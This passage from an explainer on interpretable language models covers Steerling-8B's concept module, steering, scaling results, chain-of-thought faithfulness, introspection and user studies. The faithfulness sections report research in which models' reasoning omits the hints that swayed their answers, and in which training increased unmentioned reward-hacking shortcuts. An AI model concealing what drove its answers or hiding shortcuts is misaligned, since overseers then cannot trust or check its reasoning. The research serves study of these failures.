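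The same definition affects interventions. In the "password" example, the score fell because the engineer kept the residual at its old value. If the program recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would grow by the amount removed, so the score would stay at 5.3.

Madsen and colleagues tested smaller models without a residual, in which every prediction had to come from the concepts, and these did clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without a residual, compared with 36% with one. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

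To measure how much the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues use

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score, ignoring its sign. Steerling-8B averages 0.876, while an extrapolation from smaller models had predicted 0.915. The figure counts the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't reveal how much of the output the readable labels explain. In the "password" example, the concept contribution is 4.7/5.3, or about 0.89, but the named concepts supply only about 0.42 of the score.

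Ignoring the signs can also make a large residual look small. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the score is 2. The concept contribution is then 0.9, although the residual is half the final score.

Researchers can name an unnamed concept later, but the name is then a post-hoc label, like one on a sparse autoencoder's feature.

The breakdown also starts very late in the computation. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters, and the layers before it are as opaque as in any other language model. The trace has a single step, from concepts to a token. If Steerling-8B solves a word problem and writes "42", the trace might list "arithmetic" and "shopping", but not the additions that led to 42. Unlike MYCIN's rules, the trace also doesn't relate one concept to another.

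Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". They also developed Steerling-8B, and the results reported here for it are their own.

### Steering by concept

Users can steer Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding its direction to the hidden state:

h ← h + γe

Here e is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and γ is the strength. The model adds this vector at every hidden token and in every layer from a chosen layer onwards. Because some directions affect the output more than others, the program adjusts γ so that the largest effect on any token is the same for every concept. Researchers can steer ordinary models in a similar way, but they have to estimate the direction after training.

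Suppressing a concept requires more care, because a direction that raises some tokens lowers others. When Madsen and colleagues simply subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore push the hidden state away from the concept and also lower the scores of the tokens the concept favours, without raising any others:

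new score(y) = score(y) − s × max(0, e · W_y)

where s is the strength of the suppression.

The main training stage didn't make the model reliably steerable. About a third of less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly they were injected. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had no way to respond because it had never processed such an injection in training. They added four short training phases with injected concepts. One loss rewarded the model for activating the injected concept, and another for making words associated with that concept more likely.

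For the test, the Mistral model gave texts on 72 concepts two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept appeared and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
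| Steering, before the second training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. Even after the extra training, steering's combined score was no higher than prompting's. The prompting score also comes from the model before its second training stage, and that stage may have improved its response to prompts too. Steering may still be useful where prompts fail, such as when a user tries to talk the model into a topic the operator wants to suppress. However, this benchmark tests only whether the model can introduce a concept.

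Testing at a single strength can also hide the trade-off between a strong effect and fluent writing. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a more informative test for a different design with 1.3 billion parameters. The test generates text for 100 concepts at a range of strengths and plots relevance against fluency, so readers can compare methods at the same level of fluency.

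These tests don't check the exact formula for a concept's contribution. That formula predicts the effect of editing a concept just before the output layer. Steering also changes earlier layers, which aren't simply additive, so its effect can differ from the prediction.

### The cost in capability

The table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. The first column shows each model's average score on seven tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics. The second shows the average score on six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

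| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base version of Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers' average, although the peers were trained with 2–16 times as much computing power. That is impressive for a model with a concept module, but the average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. The other four score 8 to 16 points higher. The gap is wider for the instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use and scores about a quarter below its peers' average.

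The comparison also leaves out programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the base model solved 8.5%.

The concept module is only one possible reason for the gap. Steerling-8B trained on less data than its peers, and its main training stage included little mathematics or code. The developers also made a mistake unrelated to the concepts: they hid more and more of the text as training went on, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second training stage raised that score from about 30% to 46%. Measuring how much the concept module affects performance at this size would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without it.

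### Does the cost shrink with scale?

Madsen and colleagues did make such comparisons with smaller models. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, with and without the concept module, at four levels of computing power. For each kind, they fitted a curve

loss = a × C^α

where C is the amount of computation. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as models grow. They also fitted a second curve to estimate the lowest loss each kind could reach with unlimited size and data. The loss is in nats, a unit of prediction error.

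| Kind of model | α | Lowest possible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no concepts | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion, no concepts | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

They conclude that concepts shift these curves by a small, fixed amount and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a shift in α means that the gap between two models changes as they grow. If the values in the table held at larger scales, models with concepts would eventually overtake those without. Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation. The library is the same size for every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest ones and handicaps them. As models grow, the handicap shrinks, and the loss seems to fall faster than it otherwise would. The intervals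 are also very wide, especially for the diffusion model with concepts. The results are encouraging because they show no growing penalty over the range tested, but they don't show how large the penalty would be for a much larger model.

Steerling-8B is one test of the extrapolation, since it used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments. The second curve predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The 0.11-nat difference means the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. The simple curve, which doesn't include a lowest possible loss, was much further off, with a prediction of 2.25.

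The measures of interpretability also improved with scale, including the concept contribution, but its predicted long-run value again depends on the curve used. In a fit based only on computing power, the contribution approaches 1 and the residual eventually vanishes. In a fit that treats model size and data separately, and matches the small models better, the contribution levels off at about 0.86 (0.85–0.88). Steerling-8B's contribution of 0.876 is compatible with both fits. Larger models may therefore always keep a residual similar to Steerling-8B's unless developers change the design.

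### Control that fails without a warning

Even when a model's readout shows that a concept is active, the model's text may not express it. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied this in models that write restaurant reviews with a chosen sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. The models extend the design of Sun and colleagues to control all four attributes at once. An encoder turns a review into a concept code, with 32 numbers for each attribute. Built-in classifiers read the attributes from this code, which also guides the text generator.

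During training, the code comes from a real review. When a user requests a new review, there is none to encode, so the system must find a suitable code another way. The obvious method, adjusting the code's numbers until the classifiers detect all the requested attributes, worked poorly. The classifiers detected the attributes, but the generated reviews had the right ones only 41–47% of the time in four models, compared with about 42.5% by chance. Much of the text was repetitive or unrelated to restaurants.

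Bing and Shao traced the failure to codes unlike any the generator had trained on, so the intervention wasn't valid under the five conditions. These codes were 3.3–3.7 units from the centre of the training codes by a standard measure of distance, while codes that worked were 0.5–0.6 units away. In one model, the code changed the last layer's activations by 85 times their original size.

The remedy was a small network, trained in less than a minute, that predicts the average code of real reviews with the requested attributes. With its codes, the same models got 55–76% of the attributes right, even for a combination missing from the training data. Forcing the adjusted codes to stay near the training codes also helped, but was 7–29 percentage points worse.

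These are small experimental models, so the result doesn't show that Steerling-8B fails the same way. But Steerling-8B had a related problem before its extra training, when injected directions were unlike anything it had processed. In both cases, developers could find the problem only by checking the text itself. Bing and Shao used separate classifiers for this, because the faulty codes had already passed the model's own classifiers.

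### Other ways to build a readable language model

Gao and colleagues call a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. They accept models with an extra unnamed channel as hybrids that give up some faithfulness for better performance. Steerling-8B, with its unnamed concepts and residual, fits that description. Other designs make different parts readable:

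| Design | What people can inspect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos language models | How much each input word contributes | No concepts |
| Codebook features | Which vectors from a learned list represent the text | No names, and tests only on fairly small models |
| Backpack models | Which senses of which words add to the output | No names for the senses |
| Mixture of experts | Which modules process a given input | Choosing between modules complicates training |
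| Sparse networks | Which few pathways are active | Can be harder to train and less capable |

B-cos models change how a neuron computes its output. An ordinary neuron's output depends on the cosine of the angle between its inputs and its weights. A B-cos neuron raises that cosine to a power B. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 counts as only 0.25, so inputs that match the weights poorly have less effect. This pushes the weights to line up with the evidence the network uses. Developers can add this change to an existing language model through further training. The resulting explanation consists of words in the input, so it can highlight "within the hour" but doesn't label the phrase as time pressure.

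Codebook features work more like a sparse autoencoder inside the model. The model replaces its hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, and later layers must use this approximation. This is stricter than Steerling-8B, where the residual restores everything the concepts miss. But after training, people still have to find out what each vector means.

A Backpack model gives every word several fixed vectors, which tend to capture different senses. It adds up the vectors of the words in the text, using weights that depend on the context, and predicts the next word from the sum. An engineer can see how much one sense of "bank" contributed to a prediction, and editing that sense's vector changes its effect wherever the word appears. But an opaque network sets the weights, much as an opaque selector chooses the rule in Debot and colleagues' system.

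Sparse networks may be the most promising way to get a longer trace. If most connections are inactive, researchers have fewer paths to follow through the layers and might be able to trace how one intermediate result leads to another. They would still have to work out what each result represents, since the results are unlabeled at first.

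## Does a language model's written account of its reasoning count?

Few people use models like Steerling-8B, and most who want to know why a language model gave an answer simply read what it wrote. Suppose an employee pastes a suspicious email into a chatbot. The chatbot writes that the sender has a new address and demands a reply within the hour, then gives its verdict, "phishing". Researchers call text like this, written before the answer, a chain of thought. The chatbot might instead write only "phishing" and give its reasons when the employee asks. The two accounts could be identical, but only the chain of thought can have influenced the verdict.

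### How a model writes each account

Most language models write one token at a time and compute each token from all the text so far. If a model reasons first, its answer can depend on both the question q and the steps s that it has already written. It gives the answer a with probability

p(a | q, s)

If different steps would change the probability of the answer, the steps take part in the computation. But the network still has the question and may be able to get the answer from that alone. In the extreme case, the probability is the same whatever the steps contain, so the chain of thought has no effect on the answer, however sensible it looks.

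Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. This training mostly rewards correct final answers, whether or not the model's written steps produced them.

When the employee asks for reasons afterwards, the model computes its explanation from the email, the verdict and the request. It therefore tends to write something that fits the verdict, and it will usually produce a plausible defence even if the verdict was wrong.

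### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a model is asked to explain an answer, it just runs again to produce the explanation. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the answer. Sarkar contends that the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, so the text can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may change the answer but doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

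A language model's explanations of its own answers can also be very persuasive. Sarkar describes New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and named legal databases that supposedly contained them. Sarkar therefore wants chatbots to answer requests for an explanation with a disclaimer, followed by arguments for and against the original answer. Those arguments can help a user think, even though they don't describe how the model reached its answer. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know what the formula does rather than how the model produced it.

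Sarkar's argument is weakest in its claim about access. In a single conversation, the program that runs the model usually stores intermediate results for every earlier token, which the model uses to compute later results. Some of the results behind the verdict are therefore still available when the model writes its explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses them to describe how it reached the verdict. The argument is much stronger when the explanation comes from a new conversation, where those results are gone.

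### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers can test a chain of thought by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, typically three to six sentences long. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from the part that remained. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

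One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. In its original chain of reasoning, the model multiplied the two and correctly reached 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and selected 4.67%. In this case, the written steps affected the answer.

The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

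| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model could evidently answer without the reasoning, so the chain of thought explains little about how it reached its answers. On the algebra problems, having the full chain instead of none changed more than 60% of the answers. On the logic questions, the model relied on its reasoning fairly often but became hardly any more accurate.

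Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning might help for reasons a reader can't see. Replacing it with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Having another model reword the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the phrasing didn't contain a hidden code.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) repeats such tests in several languages. Rewording the reasoning changed 16% of answers, while replacing a word with its opposite changed only 8%. The reworded versions differed considerably from the originals in content, despite instructions to preserve the meaning, so the paper counts them as damaged reasoning rather than as evidence of a hidden code.

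### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can affect a model's answer and still omit something else that affected it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who used hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

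Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only reordered the choices. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint.

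It did in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

The result also depended on the hint. Under the looser test in the last column, any reasoning that contained telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, passed automatically, and a panel of three models judged only the remaining cases.

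| Hint | Influential cases | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (looser test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
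| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two tests differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. The model nearly always mentioned the opinion in its reasoning but often didn't present it as the reason for its answer. A reader would know that the model had processed the hint but could easily conclude that the answer came from somewhere else. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, compared three ways of classifying the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

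A single percentage means little without the hint and test behind it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Some answers may also have changed by chance. With the hint about an earlier conversation, only about 11% of answers changed, so chance could account for a noticeable share of the cases where that hint went unacknowledged.

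These hints all pointed to wrong answers, and models may acknowledge helpful hints even less often. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Many users see only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are usually short summaries, which can omit a detail for many reasons. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the final answer can't tell that the model referred to the hint in its reasoning.

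### What training does to the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful without making the answers worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 percentage points, while accuracy stayed the same. In one experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

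Rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself is risky too. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without properly solving the task. During the run, the share of these shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, whereas mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure.

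### When the written steps are needed

A chain of thought can still be faithful, most likely when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. If a task is too hard for a model to do in one go, it has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the written steps are part of how it gets the answer. The algebra problems fit this pattern. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they could do more of the work without it. Today's models are far stronger than the one they tested, so they might rely less on written steps for the same algebra problems, as that model did for the easy science questions.

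Two other results support the same conclusion. *The Reliance Hypothesis* links faithfulness to how much a model relies on its written steps, and finds that reasoning is more faithful in languages with less available text. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about sound. Their answers stayed nearly the same when another model reworded the reasoning, but often changed when the researchers cut it, added logical errors or replaced it with meaningless text.

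Even then, some steps may matter more than others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites an experiment in which damaging a step no longer affected the answer if the step came after about the first 70–85% of the chain. The last steps may therefore be mainly for the reader.

A model can also rely on its written steps and still leave out something that influenced its answer. For example, it might need its written arithmetic to solve a problem but choose between two methods because of a professor's opinion, which it never mentions. Cutting the steps would change the answer, so the chain would pass Lanham and colleagues' test, but it would fail Young's because it omits the professor's opinion.

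### Can a model report its own internal states?

Explanations on request would be more trustworthy if models could detect what was happening inside them. Testing this requires knowing the right answer in advance, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey adds the direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That rate is too low for everyday explanations to be reliable, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a model never has any access to its own activations.

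*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several follow-up studies. Fornasiere and colleagues report that models can detect random noise in their activations. Lederman and Mahowald describe this kind of introspection as "content-agnostic", meaning that a model may detect a change without identifying what it was. That could work as an alarm, but the employee who asks why an email is phishing needs to know which concept was responsible.

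Other experiments ask models to predict their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with words randomly chosen from a list of 50. When the researchers then asked what its first or second word would be, the model often predicted correctly, although it had never been trained on such questions. It may have done so without inspecting anything, since the paper's explanation is that the model learned to associate each prompt with its word and gave that word when the question contained the prompt.

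#### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) directly trained several models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: what a feature inside it responds to, how replacing part of its internal activity changes its output, and how removing part of the input changes its answer. They got the correct answers from existing interpretability methods.

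For the questions about features, the explainer receives the feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt, and writes a short description such as "city names". The table compares different explainers of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The first score measures how closely their descriptions match the reference labels for features they hadn't trained on. The second measures how well their descriptions of whole activations predict where those directions are active. The maximum for both scores is 100.

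| Explainer | Match with reference labels | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70 | 21 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40 | 43 |

Training helps a model describe itself. Llama-3.1-8B also describes itself better than a model almost nine times its size does, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, describes Llama-3.1-8B just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from representing things in nearly the same way as the target model, rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also find that explainers do better the more they resemble their target.

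The researchers also acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense, because training changes the explainer but not the model it describes. The reference labels come from a sparse autoencoder, whose features can change with its random starting values. A model that learns to reproduce those labels also learns their mistakes. The questions about removing part of the input avoid this problem, because the researchers can run the model without that part and compare the result with the prediction.

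### The two accounts and the five conditions

That comparison tests agreement, which requires an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. A chain of thought fails this test when it omits a hint that changed the model's answer. For example, if it derives the answer from chemistry alone, it implies that deleting the professor's opinion would leave the answer unchanged, but the model had answered differently without that opinion. Madsen and colleagues conclude that chains of thought violate agreement because training doesn't connect the text to the computation. They are right that training doesn't guarantee this connection, but the algebra results show that it can exist anyway.

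A chain of thought can satisfy nativeness, since the model computes its answer from a text that includes the steps. If the model explains its answer only when asked afterward, the explanation can't satisfy nativeness because the answer came first. The explanation may still be accurate, but its accuracy has to be tested case by case.

Interventions on text are usually valid because language models train on an enormous variety of documents. Removing a hint from a question, for example, leaves an ordinary question. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots produces much less ordinary text, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that this is why the replacement slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks.

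Even when an explanation is in English, a familiar word can mislead, just as the label "time pressure" could in the phishing filter. The rewording experiments suggest that models mostly use the content of their reasoning rather than its exact wording, but those experiments don't test what a particular word stands for inside the network.

Neither kind of account meets the coverage condition. In a concept bottleneck model or Steerling-8B, one can measure how much of the output the concepts leave unexplained, but a paragraph of reasons provides no such measure. Even a complete chain of thought lists only intermediate results. The chatbot's first step, that the sender's address is new, came from the same opaque layers that would have produced its verdict if it had written no reasoning.

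A system can be designed so that its written steps determine its answer. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into a program and a separate interpreter runs it. For the television question, the program would multiply 0.30 by 0.24, and the answer could come only from that calculation. This resembles a concept bottleneck model, with the program in place of the named concepts. It has the same limitation, because the trace doesn't show how the model turned the question into a program. It also works only for problems that can be written as programs, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

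## Do people decide better with such explanations?

Much of the evidence that corrections help comes from simulations in which the expert knows the right value of every concept and always enters it. Real people may overlook a wrong value or not bother to correct it. They may also find an explanation convincing when the answer is wrong.

Studies with people measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: understanding, trust and decision quality. Employees understand a phishing filter if they can predict its behavior, such as whether it would still block an email if it came from a known sender. They trust the filter if they are willing to rely on it. They decide well if they open the legitimate emails and delete the fraudulent ones. Someone could trust the filter completely without understanding it, and then decide badly whenever it makes a mistake.

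### Four levels of help

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified bird photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback.

Each study had four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw the label the model had predicted. The third also saw six concepts, in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click on a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the label changed.

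Three of the email concepts pointed to fraud (problem alert, time pressure and attachment interaction) and three to a legitimate email (update notification, operational tone and reply request). The researchers removed the senders' addresses because the model didn't use them, so people lacked a cue they would normally check.

The model was right about eight of the ten items, so anyone who simply copied its labels would have scored 80%.

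| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Bogani and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer and, at the end, how much they trusted the model. They didn't test how well people understood the model.

### Emails: some protection from wrong labels

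In the email study, all three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy, but the differences between them weren't significant. The concepts mattered more on emails the model got wrong, where people who could see the concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

Neither group differed significantly from people without help, so the concepts may only have kept the label from misleading people. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and people who could edit the concepts didn't do significantly better on these emails than those who saw only the label.

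People with editable concepts made about seven changes on average over the ten emails, though 36% never changed anything. They changed 22% of the concepts that differed from the dataset's labels and 9% of those that matched. This suggests they were trying to correct mistakes, though they left most mistakes alone. Their accuracy was about the same whether they changed something (82%) or not (83%).

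Many of the changes may not have been corrections. In the model's larger test set, about 90% of the concepts matched the dataset's labels. If the share was similar in the study, most changes replaced a value that already matched its label. The labels were also debatable. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails by hand, they initially agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the birds.

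### Birds: corrections that helped

The label alone didn't significantly improve accuracy on the birds, but the label with concepts did, whether or not people could edit them. Most of this gain came from the birds the model got right. People without help identified 74% of those birds correctly, while people who saw the label identified 85% and people who also saw the concepts identified about 90%. The concepts may have given people a reason to believe a correct label for an unfamiliar bird.

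People also made better use of the editing. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. They correctly identified 88% of the birds when they changed something, compared with 79% when they didn't.

About a third of this group never clicked on a concept either. The rest had an accuracy of 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label. But people who choose to click may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding non-clickers from the email study didn't produce a comparable improvement.

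Their supplementary tables weaken that argument. In the bird study, leaving out the people who never clicked raised the group's odds of a correct answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people without help. In the email study, it raised them from 1.65 to 2.04 times, a smaller but not negligible increase. Even among those who clicked, editable concepts didn't significantly outperform view-only ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for showing concepts than for letting people edit them.

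### Confidence and trust

Help made no significant difference to people's confidence about the emails. For the birds, people who could edit the concepts were more confident than people without help (a median of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6).

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three groups that had help in either study. But people who edited concepts were less likely to agree that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label. This was one of eight questions, and the difference appeared only after the researchers excluded people who never clicked. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since the model was wrong about one item in five and editing gave people a closer look at its mistakes.

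Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could only look at the concepts seemed less likely to follow a correct label when more of its concepts were wrong. People who could edit the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was barely significant, and neither trend was significant on its own.

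### When concepts are worth showing

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are easy to identify objectively, and when people actively use them. A company might therefore get more from concepts in a tool for unfamiliar cases than in one that checks routine work. The concept "asks for a password" would also work better than "operational tone", because an employee can check the first by reading the email.

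The two studies can't show which condition matters most, because the tasks differed in several ways. People without help were about equally accurate on both tasks, but they felt more confident about the emails. Across all groups, people gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and 12% of their bird answers.

A simpler reason why corrections helped only with the birds may be that even perfect corrections would hardly have improved the email model. It reached 93% when the researchers gave it the correct concepts, compared with 92.3% without them. The bird model identified all 59 test images with the correct concepts, compared with 81.4% when it had to detect the concepts itself. Developers can compare a model's accuracy with and without correct concepts before they add an editing function.

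Getting people to use such a function is harder, since about a third of participants ignored it even though the most accurate could win a bonus. One option is to ask about only one or two concepts, such as those the model is least sure of, as Park and colleagues suggest for experts. That would take less effort than checking every box.

The yes-or-no boxes also left out how strongly the model detected each concept. The model used those scores to choose the label, so two emails with the same blue boxes could get different labels. Bogani and colleagues warned participants about this. Yes-or-no boxes are easier to use, but a person can't work out the label from them.

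### How many concepts can people use?

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It had 125 participants, most with little knowledge of machine learning. They looked at photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts they could see. A formula then used the ticked concepts to predict which of four scenes an image classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

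| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Classifier's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the formula predicted correctly when someone ticked exactly the right concepts, so the wrong predictions came from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. Longer lists took much more time without improving the predictions, and even the shortest list was only slightly better than example images.

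Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing at most 32 concepts. That limit rests mainly on participants' preferences, as 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. These preferences don't show that people can use 32 concepts well. Steerling-8B can use 32 named concepts for a single token, so a full explanation of one sentence would far exceed the limit.

This study measured whether people could use an explanation to predict what a classifier would do, which is one part of understanding. It didn't measure trust or whether people made better decisions of their own.

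Short lists also need good names. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, gave GPT-4 the names of objects in two groups of photographs and asked for seven concepts that distinguished one group from the other. They analysed the judgements of 265 people, who chose the more accurate of two lists. People preferred lists written by humans to GPT-4's in 69% of comparisons, and GPT-4's to those of a logic-based program in 63%. In the naming study for Steerling-8B, by contrast, machine-written labels did slightly better than human ones. Both studies tested only whether a description seemed to fit, not whether people could use a concept to predict a system's behaviour or make a decision.

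### Doctors

Doctors might benefit more from concepts, since they already know what the concepts mean. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested this with 116 clinicians. Their system looks for established signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the signs it had found, including their locations.

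The system's diagnosis alone raised the doctors' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles. Adding the signs as an explanation raised it only to 73.2%, which wasn't a significant improvement. But the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with 67.9% of the system's wrong diagnoses, up from 63.0%, although that increase could be due to chance.

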